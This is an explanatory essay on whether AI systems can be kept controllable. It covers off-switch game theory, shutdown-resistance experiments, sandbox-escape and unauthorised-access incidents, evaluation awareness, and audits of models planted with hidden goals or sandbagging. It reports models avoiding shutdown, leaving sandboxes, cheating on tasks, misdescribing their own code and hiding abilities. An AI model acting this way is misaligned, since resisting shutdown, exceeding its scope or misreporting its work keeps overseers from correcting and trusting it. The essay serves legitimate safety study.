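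In the game, a robot is considering a plan. It aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot gives the plan a 60% chance of being worth +1 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −3. Being off is worth 0.

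| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (60%) | If the plan is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +1 | −3 | −0.6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Defer to a person who errs one time in ten | +0.9 | −0.3 | 0.42 |

The incentive to defer is the difference between deferring and the better of the other two choices:

incentive to defer = average from deferring − the larger of (average from acting, 0)

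In this example, the robot's incentive to let the person decide is 0.6 if the person always chooses correctly and 0.42 if the person errs one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the incentive is never negative when the person always chooses correctly, and that it is strictly positive when the robot also thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot then benefits from what the person knows, because the person allows good plans and stops bad ones.

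This reasoning fails if the person's decision carries no information. If the person flipped a coin, the robot would get half of −0.6 on average, or −0.3, so it would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a shutdown to a lightning strike, which gives the robot no reason to reassess the plan.

### Certainty removes the reason to defer

Now suppose the robot is certain that the plan is worth +1. Acting at once yields 1, and so does deferring to a person who never errs, so the robot gains nothing by keeping its off switch. Deferring to a person who errs one time in ten yields only 0.9, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch.

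With the same payoffs and error rate, acting alone becomes the better choice once the robot is more than about 96% sure that the plan is good. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people make mistakes, a robot will keep its off switch only if it has some uncertainty about what they want. Some uncertainty isn't enough, though, since a robot that is 97% sure the plan is good would still bypass the person.

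Suppose a robot is 99% sure that plans like this one are good, but only 60% of them are. It estimates that acting yields 0.96 and deferring yields about 0.89, so it acts. The true expected values are −0.6 for acting and 0.42 for deferring. Overconfidence therefore gives a robot a reason to disable its off switch in the cases where people most need it.

Sometimes a machine should override the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But in their model, the machine estimates how reliable the person is, so a very capable system might treat every adult like the toddler, especially when its plans are too complicated for anyone to judge.

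Designers can't make a machine controllable simply by making it very uncertain about what people want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty will defer but be too inefficient to be useful. The game also assumes that the robot is already trying to do what is best for the person. An agent that aims for a high score from a grader would treat a shutdown as a loss of score, however uncertain it was about human wishes.

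### Removing the preference for running longer

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to design an agent that would accept shutdown even if it had the wrong goal. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The rule against causing the press excludes systems that seek shutdown, which are easy to build but useless. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes one whose reward is zero in the shutdown state and negative everywhere else, so it shuts down as soon as it can.

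Thornley proved that ordinary preferences lead an agent to interfere with its shutdown button. Suppose an agent expects a value of 10 if it keeps running and 4 if it shuts down, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone yields an average of 7. Lowering the chance to 10% raises the average to 9.4, so the agent interferes. An agent with the two values reversed would try to get the button pressed. The proof relies on several assumptions about rational choice. It also makes an assumption that matters more here: the agent cares only about what happens after the button is or isn't pressed, not whether it tampered with the button.

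Thornley's solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences, so that it prefers one run to another only if both last equally long. This differs from indifference. An agent that was indifferent between a long run and a short run would choose the long one if it contained one extra coin. Thornley's agent would prefer the long run with the extra coin to the original long run, but would still have no preference between either of them and the short run.

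The agent should be safe because resisting shutdown usually uses up resources. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or two in a long run, and blocking the shutdown button costs one coin either way. Blocking leaves it with zero coins instead of one in the short run, and one instead of two in the long run. If the agent judges each length separately, it gains nothing in return, because it places no value on making the long run more likely. If blocking cost no coins, this reasoning wouldn't rule it out.

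In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares to collect coins and can press a button that makes the run last longer. They used two measures, given here in words:

neutrality = −sum over lengths of (probability of that length × log₂ of that probability)

usefulness = sum over lengths of (probability of that length × average coins collected ÷ most coins possible in that time)

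With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures. This shows that training can produce the intended pattern of choices in a very simple setting, but not that an agent with many goals would keep the pattern in a complicated one.

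Thorstad's main objection is that the agent performs worse. If the short run allows one coin and the long run allows 100, an ordinary agent takes the long run and collects 100. Thornley's agent picks each length half the time and averages 50.5, yet it gets a perfect usefulness score because it collects every coin available in whatever time it has. Thorstad points out that the number of coins lost can grow without limit. With two equally likely lengths, the agent gets at least half of what the ordinary agent gets, but with ten it could lose almost 90%. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

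### Shutdown requests

Thorstad also doubts that shutdown is as hard to achieve as Thornley's theorem suggests. A dog may want to eat something disgusting on a walk but drop it when asked. An AI system might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that something is wrong, as in the off-switch game, and a system that cares about human wishes would also have a reason not to ignore one. Thorstad accepts that future systems may not always do what people want, but thinks this is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

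The theorem leaves such requests out, so this criticism of it is fair. But the criticism is less reassuring about systems that may not care what humans want. The experiments with o3 showed that training can make a model care more about its grader's preferences than about anyone else's. Such a model might take a request seriously only if it expected the grader to do so.

A similar dispute concerns situations that training didn't cover. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any of the goals that fit its training. If a new situation offers shutdown and nine comparable ways to carry on, at most about one in ten of those goals would favour shutdown. Thorstad replies that learning doesn't work this way, since someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. Modern models do generalise, so the assumption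 of equal likelihood seems too pessimistic, though they can also generalise from the wrong lesson.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested how existing models respond when they face shutdown. As Thorstad describes the experiment, 13 models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow shutdown, o3 avoided it in 2% of runs, GPT-5 in 0% and Grok 4 in 72%. Telling the models that this instruction took priority over all others reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

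A team at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so much of the resistance looks like confusion about which instruction mattered more. Continuing to run would have harmed nobody in this experiment, so the result is weak evidence for or against a catastrophe. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any recorded run of an agent into a shutdown test, which would let researchers test many more kinds of work.

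Some theorists have recently tried to build acceptance of shutdown into a system's goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. The converted goal meets requirements for shutting down on command and not interfering with the shutdown button, and an extension covers any new agents the system creates. Because the method works from any starting goal, it doesn't need the off-switch game's assumption that the agent already serves human interests. Developers would still have to get a trained network to adopt the converted goal.

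*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead treats shutdown as part of a game in which a person tells a machine what they prefer and whether they want it off. One of its conditions is that preferences about tasks and preferences about shutdown don't depend on each other. For example, a delivery robot's ranking of two routes should stay the same whether or not its owner is about to turn it off.

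### What the halting problem proves

Some researchers argue that no design can make advanced AI controllable. The best-known proof comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, and uses Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. It works like this:

1. Suppose there were a checker that could always tell, in a finite time, whether running a program would harm people.
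2. Take any program T with any input, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes, and never gets to the harmful part if T runs forever.
4. The checker's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes. Turing proved that nothing can do this for every T, so the checker can't exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program and take input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that nobody can write a procedure that lets the system act when its actions are harmless and stops it whenever it would do harm.

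The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can see what it will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can write programs that are easy to check and decline to run programs that are not.

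A checker can also avoid the theorem's limit if it is allowed to answer "not proved". It can then reject every program it can't prove safe, including some harmless ones. The rule that kept the battery's charge in range worked this way, without analyzing the network that proposed the actions.

Alfonseca and colleagues expected this objection and argue that restricted programs would be useless for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which require powerful general software and information about the whole world. CSER replies that even a system that surpasses people at everything they routinely do wouldn't need to run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about aren't arbitrary. That seems logically right, but in practice today's coding agents write and run new programs all day, so a developer who wanted to stay within a checkable class would have to give up this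 popular way of working or severely limit it.

### Checkable in principle

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build systems to which the theorem does not apply. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always finishes. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, and a verifier could in principle try them all and check each output against a rule. In practice there are far too many to try, as with the readings from the battery's 50 sensors.

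Each call to a language model finishes, but an agent calls the model repeatedly and may continue indefinitely, which brings back the original difficulty. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. With a limit of 1,000 steps, for instance, we know the agent will stop, but not what it might do before then, and Melo and colleagues say explicitly that stopping doesn't guarantee alignment.

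They also suggest checking each output as it appears, as in the battery example, and replacing any unacceptable one with a harmless default. Writing a rule to recognise unacceptable outputs is again the hard part when the output is as complicated as advice about a power grid.

Even tiny programs can be very hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, it was still unknown whether about 40 machines with five internal states ever stop. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, decades after mathematicians had found the winning machine. Turing's result did not rule out an answer for these particular machines, but finding one took a great deal of work.

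### Control of a far more capable system

Yampolskiy makes a wider case that doesn't depend on one theorem. The problem is defined as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. Under explicit control, people remain in charge but may give malicious or contradictory orders. Under delegated control, the system may protect people from their own mistakes, but they are no longer in charge. The types in between mix these two problems, so Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement provides both full control and full safety.

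Yampolskiy's argument applies to the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that a noughts-and-crosses program can be fully controllable and that safer AI is possible. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), a revised version of the argument, likewise concludes that advanced AI can't be "fully controlled".

No useful technology is "fully" controllable if that requires protection from all bad orders, since people can give bad orders to any machine, including a car or a crane. Yampolskiy's answer is that partial safety means nothing when human existence is at stake. But a partial measure that reduced the chance of extinction from one in ten to one in a million would be an immense improvement. His argument is a good reason to distrust promises of perfect control, but it is little help in estimating how much risk a particular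 bounded design would remove.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is practical. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people couldn't hold a much more capable system within limits, because it would find ways around them that its designers never considered. Similarly, a chess spectator can expect the stronger player to win without knowing which moves that player will make. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that control is mathematically impossible. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying he would feel relaxed about the outcome if humanity had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failure. But if a limit fails against a superintelligence, there may be nobody able to repair it.

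Their argument is strongest against limits that a system could work to defeat, such as a software barrier or a human reviewer. OpenAI's agents, which were far from superintelligent, got past a barrier by finding unknown flaws. The argument is weaker against designs that aim to produce a system that doesn't work against its limits at all. A model that only predicts protein shapes doesn't plan an escape, and a Predictor without goals, if LawZero can build one, wouldn't look for a way around its guardrail. A strong system can also be handicapped, just as the best chess program in the world will lose if it starts with too few pieces.

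The designers then have to be right about which goals and abilities the system lacks. If they are wrong, they may be facing the opponent that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, with safeguards built for a weaker one. Mateusz's upper threshold is meant to keep systems out of that range, but it works only if developers can tell when a system is approaching it.

### Breaking the claim into parts

The claim that a system is controllable is too vague to check. A safety case turns a claim like this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) review 112 studies and then adapt the method to AI.

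Each safety case in their scheme has claims that can be true or false, evidence such as test results or proofs, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. A capability-limited claim is a claim that a system is safe because of what it can't do. These claims are the most relevant to bounded systems, and Lee and colleagues divide them into two kinds.

Control-based claims depend on restrictions outside the model. A system might be unable to operate industrial equipment directly, connect to the internet, use unapproved tools, or handle anything except text. Intrinsic claims depend on the model itself, which might lack certain knowledge or have no goals that last beyond a session. The same behaviour can fall under either heading. The claim is intrinsic if a model refuses a dangerous request because of its training, but control-based if a separate filter blocks the request, in which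 case an examiner should inspect the filter.

*Position* recommends testing whether people can stop, override, redirect, constrain and audit a system. Applied to the hospital security agent that can disconnect computers, those five tests might produce claims like these:

| People can... | Claim to check | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop it | A switch that the agent can't reach halts it within ten seconds | Timed drills and an inspection of the wiring and network |
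| Override it | Staff can reconnect any computer, and the agent can't disconnect it again without approval | Tests on each type of computer |
| Redirect it | A new instruction replaces the current task within one minute | Trials with conflicting instructions |
| Constrain it | The agent never keeps more than five computers disconnected at once | A proof about the code that counts disconnections |
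| Audit it | Separate software records every disconnection | A comparison with the network's own records |

Someone who disagrees with the hospital can now point to the line they doubt. An engineer might accept the proof about the counter but ask what happens if one of the five computers runs a ventilator. Answering that would require another claim about which computers the agent may touch.

The argument also has to connect these claims to safety. Lee and colleagues give an example of a control argument for a system that could cause serious harm if unrestrained. Its three parts are that the restrictions keep the system from using its dangerous abilities, that nobody will modify it so that it can use them, and that nobody will steal the model's weights. Even with an excellent counter, the hospital could still fail on the second part if any technician could raise the limit from five to 5,000.

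Some of these arguments are deductive, so their conclusions are reliable only if their premises are true. Lee and colleagues give the example that a system with no external network access can't leak sensitive data. The reasoning is valid, but OpenAI's isolated agents did have a route to the internet. A safety case for that test should have stated the assumption that the package service was secure and required evidence for it.

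Breaking a claim into parts also shows how doubt accumulates. If a case needs five independent claims to be true and an examiner is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Backup safeguards lower the chance of failure. Two independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail only 1% of the time, though a single software flaw that disables both would undo most of that benefit.

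A case can also go out of date. An aircraft's software stays fixed after certification, but an AI supplier may update a model without telling the hospital that uses it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each case to state which changes require new evidence. At most about a tenth of the studies they reviewed connected safety claims to monitoring and management after release.

The intrinsic claims are the hardest to support. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that can't start tasks or alter parameters without explicit human instruction. Nobody can yet check a large model's goals the way an inspector can check that a machine has no network cable, so developers mostly have to rely on tests of the model's behaviour.

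## What red-teaming shows about these designs

Red-teaming means looking for conditions that make a system fail, to find its weaknesses before others do. An ordinary test checks only that the system works under expected conditions. In a bounded or auditable design, the best target for a red team is the assumption that the design depends on.

### From threat model to retest

The hospital security agent described earlier may keep no more than five computers disconnected at once. A red team could test that limit like this:

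1. The hospital and the team write a threat model, which states who or what might cause harm, what access they would have, and which harms matter. The culprit might be an outsider who wants to close the hospital, or the agent itself.
2. Before starting, they agree on what counts as a failure, how much time the team has and who will judge the results. A sixth disconnected computer would be a failure, and so might a single disconnected ventilator.
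3. The team tries to cause these failures on a copy of the network and records every attempt, including the unsuccessful ones.
4. Engineers trace each failure to its cause. For example, the hospital may have started a second copy of the agent, which kept its own count.
5. The engineers repair the cause, in this case by making all copies share one counter.
6. The team repeats its old attempts, and a second team tries new ones. Staff also check that the agent can still do its job.

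The second team is useful because a narrow repair may block only the recorded attempts. The usefulness check is needed because an agent that never disconnected anything would pass every retest. The threat model also limits what the exercise can find. If it covers only outsiders, nobody will check whether several agents could work together, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident.

Each kind of design gives a red team a different assumption to attack:

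| Design | Assumption to attack | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limits | Nobody can restore the missing ability | The ability returns after further training, or when the system receives new documents |
| Fixed permissions | Permitted steps can't add up to harm | A sequence of permitted actions has a forbidden result |
| Predictors without goals | Harm estimates aren't wrong together | The guardrail underestimates many related dangers for the same reason |
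| Proofs | The world model covers what really happens | The surroundings do something the model rules out |
| Readable internals | Examiners would notice a serious fault | Examiners approve a model in which someone has planted one |

A single observation, such as one oversized disturbance to the battery, can refute a world model. Testing the examiners of a readable model takes more preparation, because someone has to plant a fault without telling them.

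### What a clean result means

Suppose a red team makes 10,000 independent attempts under the same conditions as real use, and none causes a failure. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, and it falls to 5% at this rate:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, so the same shortcut works for any large number of clean trials:

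| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Three hundred errors in a million updates to a client database might be tolerable, but 10,000 tests without a failure are far too few when a single failure could cause irreversible harm. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day takes a million in 100 days. This is a strong reason to establish limits by design, because a proof about the hospital's counter covers every sequence of disconnections, including those no tester would ever reach.

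The bound also holds only if the checker catches every failure. If it catches only 60% of them, 10,000 clean trials provide about as much evidence as 6,000 with a perfect checker, and the bound rises to 5 in 10,000. UK AISI tested its cheating monitor against known examples and still treats the number of cases the monitor detects as a lower bound.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a search for incidents can miss one. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and a later scan of those found a fourth incident. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other case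 as serious. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare in that collection, if the automated screening didn't overlook a kind of incident that nobody had thought to describe.

### Attackers and changed conditions

The calculation assumes that harmful inputs turn up at random. Suppose one input in ten million defeats a safeguard. Ten thousand random trials have only a 0.1% chance of including it, so the test will almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. Defences generally now take longer for adaptive attackers to break, but they can still be broken. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, although finding a general bypass took several hours instead of minutes.

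A developer can cause a similar problem without any attacker. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000, and releases one that completes 10,000 trials without a failure. Each version has about a 5% chance of this, so on average one of the 20 will pass despite being no safer than the rest. Repeatedly training a model until it passes the same tests has much the same effect. New trials that played no part in choosing or training the model would give a fairer result.

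Conditions can also change between the test and real use, or the testers can be wrong about the conditions of the test itself. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly connected the tests to the open internet. The testers wanted to find out how well Claude could attack simulated computers, and that question didn't cover what it would do to real ones.

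In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected a test to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access in such tests by default.

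That is a rate of about 21%, but it doesn't predict how often Anthropic's products will do this, because the cybersecurity safeguards that the company adds to its general products were off and the task invited the model to attack things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version of the model still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because the incidents had made the company less certain.

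### Sandbox scores and evaluation awareness

Later Claude models have done much better in tests of whether they stay inside a sandbox. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.2 has less tendency to leave one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the figures. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside it:

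| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The 3.1% violation rate is much lower than Mythos 5's, and a well-built sandbox should offer far fewer openings than this one did. But the rate is still too high to rely on if a model meets such openings often. Across 100 independent openings, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.969^100, or about 96%.

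It is also unclear how much of the drop will carry over to real use. The newer model may be more restrained, or it may behave well because it is better at recognising tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models. In 96% of runs in one UK test, a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about AISI's December findings.

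A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. But suppose that a model considered this in 96% of a red team's 10,000 trials, and that its behaviour in those trials revealed nothing about how it acts when the possibility doesn't occur to it. Only 400 trials would then be informative. If the model failed in none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.75%, which allows for 7,500 failures in a million uses, compared with 300 if all 10,000 trials were informative.

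Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also miss some of its awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The two figures measure different things, accuracy and voluntary disclosure, but the gap suggests that a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it hasn't recognized one.

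Anthropic has therefore also examined the model's internals for signs of evaluation awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores the signs of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the signs connect to a definite choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how awareness changed the choices, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether to adjust the sandbox score a little or a lot.

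The most direct way to test whether a model's beliefs about its situation affect its behaviour is to change those beliefs and keep everything else the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task on which models tended to cheat. One version of the task included an extra sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

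An openly labelled benchmark would have detected only about a fifth of Fable 5.2's cheating. But even without the label, Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor, so some of the improvement on this task seems real. The experiment covered only one task and didn't measure sandbox violations, so it can't show how much of the drop to 3.1% is real.

peralice also came close to missing some of the cheating. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that the automatic graders' accusations looked like errors. On closer inspection, the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences mattered. A red team that reads only a model's account of its work can therefore record a failure as a success.

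Other experiments give mixed results. OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' written reasoning to remove or add the thought that they were being tested. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*, removing it raised the rate of covert actions (hidden rule-breaking) from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which such edits changed the models' answers little or not at all, and other work in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

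Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave in a test because it recognises that actions in a simulation have no consequences. But developers would be wrong to dismiss all bad behaviour on these grounds. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the UK incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

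They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a system that convinces itself that its victims aren't real could do the same outside a test. Good behaviour in a suspected test deserves less weight, since a reward-seeking model would show it too.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found evaluation awareness in tests of 37 open models and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they state which kind of awareness the researchers measured. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) distinguishes more generally between measuring the right property, measuring it in a setting like real use, and drawing only the conclusions that the measurement supports. Anthropic's sandbox test measures whether a model crosses a boundary, but the weakened sandbox may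 not resemble real use closely enough to support conclusions about what a model would do there.

Some bounded designs largely avoid this problem. The hospital's counter is ordinary code that works the same way in a test as in normal use, whether or not the agent believes it is being tested, and a physically disconnected cable is equally unaffected. A Predictor is more exposed, because a network that had a hidden goal and could recognise tests might give accurate harm estimates only during tests.

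### Two safeguards are safer only if they fail separately

Developers often respond to imperfect safeguards by adding more of them. If a filter and a monitor each miss 1% of harmful actions, it is tempting to conclude that the pair misses 0.01%. The correct calculation is:

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

If the filter and the monitor fail independently, the monitor still misses 1% of the harmful actions that get past the filter, so the pair misses 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of all harmful actions. If the monitor misses half of the actions that get past the filter, the pair misses 0.5%, or 50 times as many. If it misses all of them, the pair is no better than the filter alone. Out of a million harmful actions, the pair would miss 100, 5,000 and 10,000 in the three cases.

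Safeguards tend to fail together when they share a component or a weakness. Two monitors built on the same language model may misclassify the same technical command, and two software barriers may contain the same faulty library. An adaptive attacker makes this worse by looking for actions that defeat both safeguards.

A red team should therefore test safeguards together as well as separately. In 10,000 attempts, the filter in this example would fail about 100 times. If the failures are independent, the monitor should miss about one of those 100. If it misses 50, the designers need a different monitor, even though its overall miss rate is as low as they claimed. Showing directly that the pair fails no more than 0.01% of the time would take about 30,000 trials with no joint failures.

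The same reasoning applies to the claims in a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from several claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Part of the evidence comes from tests of the models, and the report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. If it is, more than one of those claims could be wrong for the same reason, and multiplying their separate probabilities of being wrong would make the argument look stronger than it is.

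### Audits of models with planted faults

To find out whether examiners would notice a hidden fault, researchers plant one without telling them what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an audit in 2025. They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how it was scored, then trained it to conceal this goal. Four teams who hadn't seen the training investigated the model.

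People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Trenton Bricken and colleagues built AI agents to play it (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*). In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to admit it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An investigating agent then had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

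The UK institute's game was harder in one respect because it included harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A red team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless a password was present, and the other three performed normally but had odd behaviours, such as switching languages. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models, then another 80 hours in which they could also train the models.

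| Audit | What the investigators had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One hidden goal | Three of four human teams found it |
| Bricken and colleagues | The same hidden goal | A single AI agent found it 13% of the time; pooling many agents raised this to 42% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models | 35.5% success with ordinary chat, 58.0% with the best tool |
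| Taylor and colleagues | Which of five models were sandbagging | One of five classified correctly, then two of five |

Pooling agents helped less than it could have. If the agents' attempts had been independent, and the process that combined them had recognised every correct answer, four agents would have reached about 43%. Many agents reached only 42%, so they probably tended to make the same mistakes, or the combining process missed some correct findings. Individual agents did tend to fixate on their first ideas.

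The AuditBench results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. If one model in ten had a serious hidden fault, and an audit with a 58% chance of detecting such a fault found none, the probability that the audited model had one would fall from 10% to about 4.5%. If the audit had only a 22.2% chance of detecting the fault, the probability would fall to about 8%.

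Tools for looking inside the models gave the auditing agent limited help. They raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models easiest to audit, but made it slightly less successful than ordinary chat did on models trained more strongly not to confess. The best tools used another model to generate a wide variety of prompts, without looking inside the model being audited.

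One reason is that noticing a clue is easier than working out what it means. In models that cheated on programming tests, an interpretability tool picked up signals related to the format of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong hint, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the cheating. In another case, the same kind of tool raised the number of successes from one to eight in 16 attempts by drawing attention to AI regulation, though some of the outside tools reached 15.

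These findings are a limited warning for auditable designs, because Llama was not designed to be readable and its internal signals are noisy. A weight-sparse model might give the agent much clearer clues. However, Sheshadri and colleagues caution that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually, so the success rates could also be too optimistic.

The UK game shows how badly false alarms can undermine an audit. In the first phase, the investigators missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Tools that read the models' internal signals worked better than reading transcripts, but the harmless models' odd behaviour made these tools less reliable too. Training the models helped the investigators find the sandbagger they had missed, but they still judged only two of the five models correctly, the same score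 they would have got by flagging every model.

They did find a promising repair, which was to train the models on a single correct example of a task. This restored the sandbagging models' full performance on that task. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was a poor way to tell which models were sandbagging, but a developer who only wants to measure a model's abilities accurately doesn't need to know that. Taylor and colleagues warn that models that hide their abilities because of their own goals may be harder to repair than models with a password. They also note that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few for any statistical guarantee.

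### Which designs red teams have tested

The models in these audits, and in the sandbox and awareness tests, were all general language models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. A sandbox score for Mythos shows how a general model behaves when a boundary has a gap, but not whether a system built to lack certain abilities or goals really lacks them.

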